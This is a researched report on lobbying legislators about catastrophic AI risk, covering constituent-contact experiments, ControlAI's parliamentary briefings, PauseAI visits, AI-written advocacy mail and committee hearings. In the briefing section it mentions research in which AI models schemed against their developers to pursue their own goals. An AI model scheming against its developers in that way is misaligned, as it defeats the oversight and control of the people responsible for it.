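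Legislators in the groups that received calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Receiving more calls made no further detectable difference. Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a few calls are enough to influence them. The effect did not differ detectably by party, gender or how competitive the district was, but Michigan has only 148 legislators, too few to rule out such differences.

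Bergan had earlier suggested that phone campaigns might work better than email (reproduced in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?*, 2009). The effect of calls in Michigan was smaller than that of emails in New Hampshire, but the bills and legislatures were too different to show that email works better.

These experiments are the best evidence on constituent contact because they randomly assigned who received the messages and measured votes. But they cover only two bills, and the Michigan campaign faced little organised opposition, although at least one conservative Christian group and some Republican legislators objected to the bill. Neither experiment shows whether constituent contact works when a wealthy industry is lobbying the same offices for the opposite outcome, as AI companies often are.

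### What staff report, and what they get wrong

The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, has surveyed staff about what sways an undecided member. Staff rank constituent visits highest, then individual messages, then lobbyists, and form messages last. In one survey, about 70% of offices said that fewer than 50 personal messages could make an undecided member consider a request.

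These answers are weaker evidence than votes. Staff have an obvious reason to say that constituents matter more than lobbyists, and they may sincerely misjudge what moves their boss. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that lobbyists claim policymakers listen to them more than to constituents, but lobbyists also have a reason to say so. The surveys are more useful for comparing types of constituent message, since an office has less to gain by pretending to prefer a visit to a form email.

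There is better evidence that staff do not know what their constituents think. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed 101 senior staffers from 91 offices in August 2016. They asked each staffer what share of constituents supported each of five policies, and compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. They found that 91% of the staffers underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon emissions. Yet more than 80% had said that constituents' opinions were very or extremely important to their advice.

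Neither long experience in Congress nor, generally, a close election made the guesses more accurate. Staffers tended to assume that constituents agreed with them, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups made larger errors. Only 9.6% of those invited took part, and none of the five policies concerned AI. Still, a staffer who hears about AI mainly from technology companies could easily make the same mistake, and letters from the district would help correct it.

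The survey also included an experiment in which each staffer imagined receiving 2, 20 or 200 letters about a bill, with similar or different wording, from one of three kinds of writer. When the writers worked for a large local company, 62% of staffers thought the letters at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% for ordinary constituents and 29% for members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Over a third of those who read about the nonprofit's members called their letters "not at all representative". Each group contained only 17 to 36 staffers, so the percentages are imprecise, but someone worried about AI should probably introduce themselves as a local nurse or engineer before mentioning any campaign.

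*Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* uses the same experiment to test the effect of the number of letters. On a four-point scale of how likely they were to mention the letters to the member, staffers who imagined 20 letters scored almost a full point higher than those who imagined two. Going from 20 to 200 added less than half a point, and did not clearly increase the weight staffers gave the letters in their advice. Similar wording lowered both scores by about half a point. As in Michigan, the first few messages seem to have most of the effect. A local group with 20 members would do better to have each member write a letter than to spend the same hours collecting 200 signatures on a template.

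### From state bills to AI

Bergan warns that contact would presumably have less effect on issues that are better known and more partisan than school bullying. Catastrophic AI risk was obscure enough in 2023 to resemble the Michigan bullying bill. It is no longer obscure in Congress, where members hear about AI from party leaders, companies, donors and the president. But party lines on AI are still less fixed than on guns or abortion, and a particular clause on auditing or incident reporting may get very little attention even when AI is in the news.

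The size of the constituency matters too. The New Hampshire campaign sent about one email for every 1,000 constituents, and the lowest Michigan target was about one call for every 4,000 people in a state House district. In a US House district of roughly 760,000 people, the same proportions would mean about 760 emails or 180 calls. No experiment shows that the proportion determines the effect, but these figures are more realistic for Congress than three emails. A British MP represents around 100,000 people, close to the figure for a Michigan state representative, so the Michigan result may carry over better to Westminster in this respect. But party discipline is much stronger there, so a question or a signature is a more plausible result than a changed vote.

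*Writing Your Representatives* tries to estimate how many messages it takes to change one legislative outcome. It starts from vote shifts somewhat smaller than those in the experiments, uses congressional records to judge how often such a shift would reverse a result, and scales up for population and for the greater prominence of Congress. The median estimate is 17,000 messages in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million in Congress, with a 90% range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million.

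In the earlier example, a four-hour meeting matched a $100 donation at a chance of 1 in 400 million. A chance of 1 in 2.2 million is about 180 times higher, so on those assumptions sending the message would do more good than the donation even if only one AI bill in 100 reached a vote. But the model gives every message an equal share of the effect, while the Michigan experiment found no gain from sending 65 calls instead of 22. The model also omits the chance that a leader never schedules the vote, as happened with the AI bills of September 2026. The estimate justifies spending ten minutes on a letter, but it is too uncertain to support a multimillion-dollar email campaign.

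Contact can also have effects beyond a single vote. A political scientist writing in The Monkey Cage (2013) interviewed more than 80 House members and senior staff, and found that letters, emails and calls influence how legislators see their districts, which affects what they do in Congress. A member who comes to believe the district worries about superintelligence might raise it in a hearing years before any bill is ready.

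### ControlAI's emails and PauseAI's visits

The most specific figures on constituent email about AI come from ControlAI. lgonza and a co-author report in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that the group's British subscribers, about a quarter of a list of more than 200,000, have sent over 10,000 emails. They estimate that these emails alone led about 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign ControlAI's statement, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. At one to three minutes per email, each signature took 17 to 100 hours, spread across many supporters. By comparison, about half of the previously uncommitted politicians who met ControlAI's staff, online or in person, went on to sign.

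The estimate rests on the campaign's own judgement of why people signed, and both authors belong to a volunteer community that collaborates with ControlAI. Some signatories might have signed anyway. The estimate could also be too low, because if an MP agrees to a briefing after 15 emails and then signs, the signature may be credited to the briefing instead of the emails. ControlAI could test this with Bergan's method by choosing half of the uncommitted MPs at random, asking subscribers in those constituencies to write first, and comparing the two halves' signatures and accepted meetings a few months later.

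Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign of 2005 to 2008 offers a rough comparison. It persuaded around 200,000 people to write to their MPs about climate change, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, about one for every 490 writers. Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008. But signing such a motion commits an MP to very little, and most people already accepted that climate change was real. The letters were also part of a much larger effort, with more than 120 staff and a coalition of over 100 organisations.

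PauseAI US has put more of its effort into visits. De Simone reports that dozens of citizens from 18 states met with their congressional offices during PauseCon DC, a conference the group held in Washington in April 2026. The organisers ran a lobbying workshop before the meetings and arranged most of them, which spared newcomers one of the hardest steps. Close to 100 people attended a rally outside the Capitol on 13 April.

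The visitors mainly asked offices to support an international treaty to pause AI development and to make a public statement about extinction risk. If an office was unwilling to go that far, they could suggest the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. They also asked members of some committees to hold a hearing. Most visitors spoke to staffers. One group had booked a meeting with a House member, but because of a vote she had time only for a quick greeting.

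A trip like this takes each participant several days and costs hundreds of dollars in travel, while an email takes a couple of minutes. The surveys suggest that offices give visits more weight, but nobody has tested whether the extra weight justifies the extra time and money. Staffers are polite to almost everyone, so a pleasant meeting is weak evidence that the visit worked. The better measure is how many offices later do what the visitors asked. People who cannot travel can still speak to staff face to face at the legislator's local office.

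### Machine-written mail

Campaigns could produce messages cheaply long before chatbots. In *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Lowell argues that 10,000 emails now cost about as much to produce as 100, so legislators can no longer judge from the number how much people care. The Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’* advises campaigners that legislators take messages less seriously as the volume grows, though it admits this is an oversimplification. This claim is compatible with the staff experiment, in which 20 letters did better than two, because real campaigns can send thousands.

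In the House, mail from advocacy campaigns now arrives through a separate channel, which *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* suggests may make it easier to discount. One chief of staff recalled replying to a constituent who then denied having written, apparently because they had forgotten signing a form email.

Staff can spot form emails because the wording repeats. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its internet rules, but only 6% were unique, so manipulation was easy to detect. Language models make this repetition avoidable by writing a different letter every time.

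Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would notice that a machine had written their mail, as they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020, they had students write advocacy letters from the left and the right on six issues, and used the letters to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by the model, to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies. The reply rates differed by only two percentage points overall. They were almost identical on guns and health, but the rate for the model's letters was about four points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

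The model made some odd mistakes, including a letter from a single father named "Rebecca Johnson". Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* quotes a legislator asking whether Rebecca was really the writer's name. Current models rarely make errors like that, so offices would probably find it harder to tell AI letters from human ones today than in 2020. But the experiment measured replies, and an office can answer a letter without giving it any weight.

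Detection software is an imperfect defence against machine-written letters. Kreps and Kriner cite detectors that are close to 90% accurate. If such a detector were wrong equally often about human and machine text, it would flag about 100 of every 1,000 genuine letters, and no office wants to accuse real constituents of being machines. Kreps and Kriner suggest that staff look for details about the district, and that legislators rely more on town meetings and polls. Offices may also start using AI to answer letters. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments in which AI assistance increased constituents' trust by making replies more personal. A legislator's office could then exchange letters with thousands of real or invented constituents without any human having thought about the subject.

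Having a chatbot draft a letter about AI saves a worried constituent perhaps 15 minutes, but it removes most of the evidence that the writer cares. A short, clumsy letter that mentions a local school or a conversation at the last town hall is harder to mistake for machine output, and a constituent who asks the question in person leaves no doubt that they care about the answer.

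## Briefing legislators one at a time

In a private briefing, a legislator can spend 45 minutes asking basic questions about AI, which isn't possible with a letter or phone call. The person giving the briefing does not have to be a constituent. ControlAI has held hundreds of these meetings and published unusually detailed figures about them, though almost all of the figures come from ControlAI or people who work with it.

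### The Direct Institutional Plan

*The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out ControlAI's two-part strategy. Advocates first design policies to stop the development of superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. These include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a licensing system for advanced AI, and a rule that companies must show, before running a model, that it will not use forbidden capabilities such as hacking. Advocates then inform everyone relevant in the democratic process, including civil servants and journalists, and try to persuade each person to take a position on those policies.

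With legislators, as lgonza and a co-author describe it, the work has five steps:

1. **Cold outreach.** Staff write to legislators who have never heard of them and ask for a meeting.
2. **Briefing.** One or two advisers explain the risk and answer questions.
3. **Sign-up.** The legislator agrees to put their name to a statement.
4. **Public statement.** The supporter speaks or writes about the risk. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), for example, one supporter quoted the statement and argued for a law covering only the most powerful systems.
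5. **Parliamentary action.** Supporters ask questions, seek debates or propose laws. They have already brought about two House of Lords debates, and in November 2026 Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that a Plaid Cymru signatory would open one in the Commons.

The British statement in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is three short paragraphs long. It begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. Signatories then affirm that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security" and ask Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

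Signatories note that eminent people have said AI could cause extinction, but they do not make that claim themselves or call for a ban.

Anyone can follow the same plan in their own country. ControlAI's *How to Help* suggests finding the officials most relevant to AI, making the case to them and offering a policy brief. ControlAI staff will schedule a call with anyone who has contacted more than five officials.

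### From the first email to a signature

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 of them, roughly a third each from the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures. She described her method in an article for ControlAI. She began by looking for legislators interested in AI, but this was slow, and writing to everyone worked better than she expected. She kept writing to people who did not answer, and nobody was angry with her for it, while some thanked her.

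García Martínez starts a meeting by showing the legislator who is worried about AI. If an adviser simply says that AI poses an extinction risk, the legislator will ask how, and an unknown adviser has little authority to make the case. So she hands over the list of people who signed the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, explains who Hinton and Bengio are, and points out the heads of the AI companies. Some legislators look uncomfortable as they read the names. She tells legislators that she felt the same and wondered what was behind the concern.

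She then explains how AI works, assuming no prior knowledge and avoiding terms like "frontier systems". She says AI is "grown, not built", because a model learns its behaviour from data. Engineers do not write that behaviour line by line and cannot fully explain it. She waits until after this explanation to describe research in which models schemed against their developers. Some listeners assume that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme, so she explains that it only has to work out that its developer's plan does not serve its goals.

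A legislator who signs will have to justify the decision to colleagues and constituents, so the briefer prefers a few easily repeated points over a dense argument. She also brings newspaper articles, which legislators often ask to keep, and the results of a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. The poll result shows which side voters are on, but not how much the issue matters to them.

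At the end of the briefing, she asks the legislator to support the statement and asks whether a colleague might also be interested. If she has trouble reaching that colleague, she asks for an introduction.

Manners matter too. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls her alarm when her colleague accepted an MP's offer to fetch coffee, although the queue was long and the meeting was already late. The colleague told her afterwards that visitors who have time only for their talking points look like salespeople. García Martínez also recommends wearing a suit.

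She judged that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI and mostly used chatbots for simple tasks such as drafting a speech. This is one adviser's impression of people who agreed to a meeting. Legislators who already knew the subject may have seen no need for a briefing, or may have been the keenest to accept one, so the figure for Parliament as a whole could be higher or lower.

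One in three of the legislators she met signed. Their party made less difference than she had expected. A background in computing mattered more, as did an interest in other problems that require countries to cooperate, such as climate change.

### Whether the replies to common doubts hold

Some legislators suspect that company heads talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful and attract investment. García Martínez answers that Bengio and Hinton give the same warning, that Hinton left Google to speak about it, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. This is a good reply to the suspicion, but it does not show that the fear is justified, since sincere people can be wrong. The reply is also awkward for an adviser who has just cited the company heads to win the legislator's attention. The adviser would do better to concede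 that executives have mixed motives and move on to the scientists and the test results.

Others are defeatist and ask how governments could manage something as powerful as AI when they cannot even remove suicide videos from the internet. García Martínez replies that this is why they should act now, because nobody can uninvent a technology after its release. That is a reason to act early, but it doesn't address whether governments can control AI at all. A better answer is that policing social media means dealing with posts from billions of people, while only a few companies can train the most capable models. That may change if training becomes much cheaper.

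One parliamentarian told her that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. She suggests asking whether boards always function perfectly, but that is a weak argument for regulation, since nobody thinks regulators do either. Directors' incentives are a better reason for doubt. Directors answer to the company, while most of the people who would die in a catastrophe own no part of it, so even a competent board may accept more risk than the public would.

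Her most general argument is that AI developers should have to demonstrate safety first, as makers of bridges, drugs and aircraft must. She acknowledges that an opponent can dispute the comparison. Engineers know how much load a bridge has to carry and can test it, but there is no agreed test for whether people could control a superintelligence. Until one exists, requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban. ControlAI would welcome that effect, but a legislator should be told about it openly before agreeing to hold AI to the same standard as a bridge.

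Advisers also now have much better examples to offer people who doubt AI's capabilities. A staffer once told García Martínez that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. In April, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had withheld a model from public release because it could quickly find and exploit serious security flaws.

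### Where 125 signatures came from

lgonza and the co-author report that 125 parliamentarians, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, had signed the statement by 5 May 2026. By then, about three advisers had held more than 160 meetings. Of the legislators they met, about 48.5% then did what ControlAI asked.

If each of 160 meetings involved one uncommitted legislator, the 48.5% conversion rate would produce about 78 signatures, leaving 47 unexplained. lgonza credits 5 to 10 of those to constituents' emails, which leaves 37 to 42. Most of these probably came from legislators who signed without a meeting or in person before their meeting started, since the conversion rate excludes both groups. García Martínez says that supporters began introducing colleagues once the campaign had 40 to 50 of them, and that legislators found it easier to join when people they trusted already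 had.

The gap may be larger than that. In García Martínez's tally up to February 2026, 126 of about 150 meetings were first briefings given directly to a legislator. The rest were follow-ups or meetings with staffers alone. If the same proportion held for the 160 meetings, about 134 of them could have converted a legislator, which would give 65 signatures and leave 60 unexplained. The gap would be smaller if some meetings included several legislators.

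The share of meetings that led to a signature also appears to have risen. One in three of the first 70 is about 23 signatures, so reaching 78 would have required about 55 from the next 90 meetings, or 61%. The advisers may have improved with practice, or supporters may have introduced them to colleagues who were already inclined to agree. Some legislators from the first 70 meetings may also have signed months later. The reason matters to anyone hoping to copy the method, because newcomers can learn the pitch but will have no supporters to introduce them.

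ControlAI has not published how many legislators ignored or refused its requests for a meeting. Andrea (2026), writing for the group, says it started with cold outreach to all lawmakers. About 59 of García Martínez's 140 first briefings were with MPs or their staff, covering 9% of the Commons. People who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the argument than people who don't, so we can't assume that half of the other 91% would sign.

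The campaign gained signatures more slowly after its first year, although García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that its message was spreading faster and faster. It passed 100 supporters in December 2025, about a year after it began by lgonza's account, and added about 25 in the next five months. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) still put the total at more than 125. Signatures are only one measure of the campaign's progress. Speeches and questions in Parliament may have become more frequent, and staff had begun to spend time on a harder request.

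Its exact length is uncertain too. lgonza counts sixteen months from December 2024, while García Martínez says she and her colleagues began asking for signatures in September 2024.

Three advisers working for sixteen months put in 48 months of work, or about eight working days per signature. That is roughly 60 hours, within the range of 17 to 100 hours that supporters spent on emails for each signature those emails produced. But ControlAI has to pay its advisers, and the calculation leaves out help from the rest of a staff of 9 to 15. It also assumes that none of the legislators would have signed without a briefing, though some, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, knew the subject long before ControlAI contacted them.

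### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has since taken the method abroad. According to its *Superintelligent AI*, it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, the United States and Germany, up from 279 in March 2026.

| Country | Briefings | Staff doing them | The ask | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | More than 160 meetings by May 2026 | About 3 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | More than 125 |
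| Canada | More than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months | Mainly 1 | An international regime to prohibit superintelligence | More than 30 |
| United States | More than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025 | About 1.2 | A global prohibition on superintelligence | No figure given |

The rows are not directly comparable because the British figure is for meetings, the Canadian one is for legislators, and the American one is for legislators and staffers combined.

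Samuel Buteau, an AI safety researcher who used to work with Bengio, leads the Canadian work. ControlAI reports that he and his colleagues have briefed about 13 legislators a month, while the British team averaged just over three meetings a month per adviser. Part of the difference is because two advisers attended most of the British meetings. Buteau could also draw on what the British team had learned, and many more people had heard of the risk by then.

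Thirty of the 120 Canadian legislators, or one in four, are supporters. That is about half the British rate, but Canadians have to endorse a prohibition. ControlAI also launched the Canadian statement after many of the briefings, so more of those legislators may still sign. The count is ambiguous because one MP, Martin Champoux, signed the Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for all the Bloc Québécois MPs, which could count as one supporter or as the whole caucus.

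In the United States, most of the meetings are with staff. As of May, lgonza counted briefings with 18 members of Congress and with staff at more than 90 offices. ControlAI doesn't publish a number of American supporters, so it is unclear how many of the offices it met will act.

### What to lead with, whom to meet and what to ask for

ControlAI insists on raising extinction openly. Its *Designing the DIP* argues, as Alfour does, against telling governments something milder, because evasion destroys trust and a danger nobody mentions in public will never get a public response. The campaign has some evidence for this. When García Martínez first showed the British statement to several staffers and MPs, they all wrongly predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

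But ControlAI has never tested its approach against starting with more immediate harms, such as deepfakes or cyberattacks. García Martínez herself observes that sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to question existing law and to want to understand AI better. An advocate could reasonably begin with a harm the legislator already knows about and raise extinction risk later in the same meeting. The order is a tactical choice, and it amounts to the evasion ControlAI objects to only if the advocate never mentions extinction.

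Whether to meet the member or a staffer depends partly on the country. In Britain, 126 of García Martínez's 140 first briefings were with the legislator in person, which would be very hard to match in Congress. A member can agree to sign on the spot, which staffers usually can't do. But staffers ask more questions and are more candid about what they don't understand, so García Martínez tries out new arguments on them. They are also likely to draft whatever the office does next. It is probably best to meet the member and a staffer together.

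Experts can also brief many legislators at once. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported that Hinton and two other experts would address senators from both parties on 16 September. This format uses a famous scientist's time well, but senators may be reluctant to ask basic questions in front of colleagues, and the experts can't as easily press each senator for an answer.

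A mild request usually attracts more signatures than a demanding one, but each signature reveals less about the person who signed. In Britain, ControlAI began with a mild request and later made a more demanding one. In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a ControlAI-drafted bill to ban superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. Even if all of them came from the 93 Westminster supporters of the earlier statement, roughly a quarter of that group did not sign the letter. Some may have lacked time or an invitation, but others presumably wanted regulation without a ban.

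The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, so it is very unlikely to become law. Still, the concrete demand forced ministers to take a position, which a general call for regulation had let them avoid.

In Washington, ControlAI asks only for a global prohibition. It says it does not support policies that leave the extinction risk unaddressed, such as moratoriums on data centres. PauseAI US, by contrast, gave its visitors a smaller request to fall back on. García Martínez compares policy to a building, and says advocates should protect the load-bearing walls but not lose the permit over a windowsill. For ControlAI, prohibition is one of those walls. A group that thinks independent audits would substantially reduce the risk should be more flexible, because a sympathetic office that won't support a ban could still back an auditing bill.

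### How a good meeting can mislead

Legislators, like their staff, are polite to almost everyone, so García Martínez judges a meeting by what the legislator does, such as signing, introducing a colleague or offering to sponsor an event in Parliament. If a legislator promises to ask a question, the adviser should write down the date and check later whether the legislator asked it.

A signature can also overstate how well a legislator understands the issue, because someone can sign after 45 minutes and be unable to explain it the following week. The first ten signatories took a risk on an unfamiliar cause, but the hundredth could see 99 colleagues already on the list. García Martínez regards this momentum as a success, and it does help win meetings, but it makes each later signature weaker evidence of understanding.

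Some signatories understand the issue well and want something different from the campaign. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath signed the British statement. In a Lords debate in January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he said that he was no Luddite and urged the government to consider safeguards so that development of superintelligence "proceeds only in a safe and controllable manner". ControlAI believes that nobody can develop superintelligence safely. Hunt's speech is consistent with the statement he signed, but his signature was not enough to show that he supported a ban.

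The third danger is one-sided information. The adviser chooses the evidence, and usually no sceptic is in the room to challenge it. Errors can then spread as volunteers copy the material. *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, which Torres (2026) made from ControlAI and PauseAI resources, gives sensible advice, such as admitting ignorance and keeping the last eight minutes of a half-hour meeting for questions and the ask. But it suggests answering "experts disagree" by saying that they differ only on whether the risk is 10% or 50%, and that "Even the floor is 10%." In the 2023 survey, the median AI researcher's estimate was 5% on most wordings of the question, and some experts think the danger is negligible.

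Torres also presents as an established figure what was only a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, that researchers "maybe" understand 3% of how AI systems work. Torres calls García Martínez's 140 briefings "congressional", although they took place in Britain. None of these errors is serious, but a staffer who looks one up may distrust everything else the visitor said.

AI companies give one-sided briefings too. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models in the spring of 2026, according to Axios. Ministers at the British department responsible for AI held almost nine meetings with industry for every one with anybody else, by lgonza and the co-author's count. Several parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

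That is a good reason to give legislators the view they are missing, but advisers should still include the case against that view. An adviser could bring a page listing the best objections and naming scientists who hold them. Legislators will probably hear those objections from a company anyway, and they are more likely to trust an adviser who raised them first.

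## Testifying before committees and expert panels

Committee witnesses speak on the record, often beside someone who disagrees with them. A hearing can put catastrophic AI risk on a legislature's agenda, give members lines to repeat, and make a minister answer for a policy. It seldom changes votes by itself. The best-known hearings on the subject, held in the US Senate in 2023, led to a detailed plan for licensing AI developers that Congress never voted on.

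### Getting invited, and what happens in the room

In Congress, the chair calls a hearing and picks most of the witnesses. The minority party usually names one or two, and in most committees it can demand a day for its own witnesses if the majority allows it none. Experts who want an invitation therefore need to be known to the committee's staff. In Canada, each party on a committee proposes names and the clerk sends the invitations.

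British committees publish calls for written evidence that anyone may answer, and Canadian committees also accept written briefs from the public. ControlAI has given spoken evidence to four Canadian committees and written evidence to three of them.

Witnesses normally send in a written statement and then speak for about five minutes. Members then take turns asking questions, and the answers count against each member's time. In Congress, members can send further questions afterwards, and the written replies become part of the record. Some US committees put witnesses under oath, but lying to Congress can be a crime even without an oath. British and Canadian committees rarely use oaths, and parliamentary privilege protects their witnesses from being sued over what they say.

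Witnesses may get little notice. Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer, told Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2025) that his invitation had arrived a week earlier. An expert who hopes to testify should have a five-minute statement and a short brief ready before an invitation arrives.

### Research on hearings

Political scientists know more about who speaks at hearings than about what the hearings achieve. In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You collected records of about 755,000 witnesses at more than 74,000 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. They found that partisan considerations affect how much committees rely on outsiders and which outsiders they invite. So a chair may invite a witness only because the chair expects to like the testimony.

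Members also use hearings to send messages. Park's *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021) scored members' statements in 12,820 House hearings and found more grandstanding among members with less power over legislation. A member who gives a long speech and asks the witness no question is probably one of these less powerful members.

In *Interest Organizations, Information, and Policy Innovation in the U.S. Congress* (2007), Paul Burstein and Elizabeth Hirsh compared testimony on policy proposals with what happened to those proposals. They found that testimony about whether a policy would work was linked to the policy's chance of becoming law. This is a correlation, but it suggests that AI experts should spend less of their five minutes of testimony on the size of the danger and more on why a particular provision would reduce it.

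Investigative hearings can also hurt a president. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler found in *Investigating the President* (2014) that presidents' approval fell when Congress held more of these hearings. Democrats will be able to hold them on AI from January 2027. That would draw attention to the issue, but hearings aimed at Trump could make Republicans less willing to support a bill.

None of this research isolates the effect of a hearing on a vote. Committees hold hearings on subjects their members already care about, so a bill that follows a hearing might have appeared anyway.

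### The US Senate hearings of 2023

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley held the two hearings that first brought catastrophic AI risk to wide attention in Congress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist and critic of the AI industry, testified in May. Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified in July with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

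| Witness | Main requests | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | An agency to license the most capable models; safety standards; independent audits | No licensing agency; a White House task force has told developers to hire outside auditors |
| Marcus | Safety review before wide release, as for drugs; an agency able to recall products | Congress has passed neither |
| Montgomery | Rules for risky uses of AI rather than for the technology; no new agency | No comprehensive federal law on uses |
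| Amodei | A secure supply chain for chips and models; testing and audits; money for research on testing | The Commerce Department set up a testing institute in 2023, but companies took part voluntarily |
| Bengio | International coordination; research on safety and on defences against dangerous AI | Bengio now chairs the *International AI Safety Report* |
| Russell | A right to know when one is dealing with a machine; a kill switch; recall of systems that break the rules | A kill-switch bill had not reached the floor by September |

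Senator John Kennedy got the clearest proposals in May by asking each witness which two or three reforms they would make if they were in charge. Altman's answer is in the first row of the table.

In another, less successful exchange, Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman replied about jobs. Altman told the senators that the industry could do significant harm to the world only after Marcus pointed out that he had never said what his worst fear was. He still didn't mention extinction, although the *Statement on AI Risk*, which he signed two weeks later, did.

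Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework in September 2023 that proposed an independent body to license developers. It resembled what Altman and Marcus had requested, so the hearings probably influenced its content. The two senators introduced a narrower bill on testing in 2025, and were still asking their leaders for a vote in September 2026, as Solender reported. The hearings may have helped keep both senators engaged for three years, but the senators were already interested enough to organise them.

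### The Canadian hearings

Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP, proposed the ethics committee's study of AI and told the committee that a statement by leading scientists "blew me away". He called it the "Statement on Superintelligence", but the sentence he described, which compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, comes from the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. Andrea credits ControlAI's work for the Canadian hearings. Campaigners may have shown Thériault the statement, but he doesn't mention them in his account.

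On 26 November 2025 the committee heard Guilmain alongside Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. Bourgon asked MPs to say publicly that the race to superintelligence is too dangerous, to start an international conversation, and to have company heads testify under oath. He also explained MIRI's proposal for an "off-switch", the legal and technical capacity to restrict AI development if governments later agree to.

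The MPs wanted practical detail. One asked where a global conversation should start. Bourgon mentioned the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but left the choice to diplomats. His answer was honest but gave her no next step. Another MP asked whether Parliament should use AI. Bourgon said yes, and added that an AI model had helped him write his speech.

Guilmain did not deny the danger, but he warned against assuming that newer, faster or heavier laws are better. He said privacy, copyright and liability law already covers much of what AI does. As an example of excessive burden, he described a small-town gym that wanted to use AI to give members feedback on their movements and would face a lot of compliance work under the European Union's AI Act. He also questioned a moratorium on superintelligence, which he said neither he nor anyone else could define.

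The gym example is a good argument against a broad AI law but a poor one against rules for superintelligence, because gyms won't be building it. The problem of definition is harder, because a regulator needs something to measure before the dangerous system exists, such as computing power or the ability to do AI research without people. Gabriel Alfour, testifying the following week, conceded that these precursors are a "moving target". A law could let a regulator update the thresholds, but Guilmain had already complained that Canada's abandoned AI bill left too much to later regulations, with about 70 references to them in 20 pages.

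Alfour appeared on 1 December with Connor Leahy, his colleague at the AI safety company Conjecture and an adviser to ControlAI. According to the ethics committee's December 2025 transcript, Leahy recommended that Canada:

1. recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause human extinction;
2. begin negotiating an international ban;
3. prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on Canadian soil.

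Alfour spent most of his five minutes on the history of the warnings, how AI works and international rules. He had just turned to what Canada could do at home, and had said "For example", when the chair stopped him. A few minutes later, an MP asked whether Canada would fall behind if it left the race. Alfour had 20 seconds to answer and got through one of his three points. Because time can run out like this, a witness should start with what they want the committee to do.

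Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out of a treaty. Alfour answered that everyone would lose if any country built superintelligence, but that countries gain from stronger systems until then, which is why they need an agreement. The answer is coherent, but Alfour conceded most of the objection, because countries have a reason to keep racing up to a threshold that nobody can locate in advance. Leahy added that data centres are fairly easy to find, while a finished model is a file that anyone can copy.

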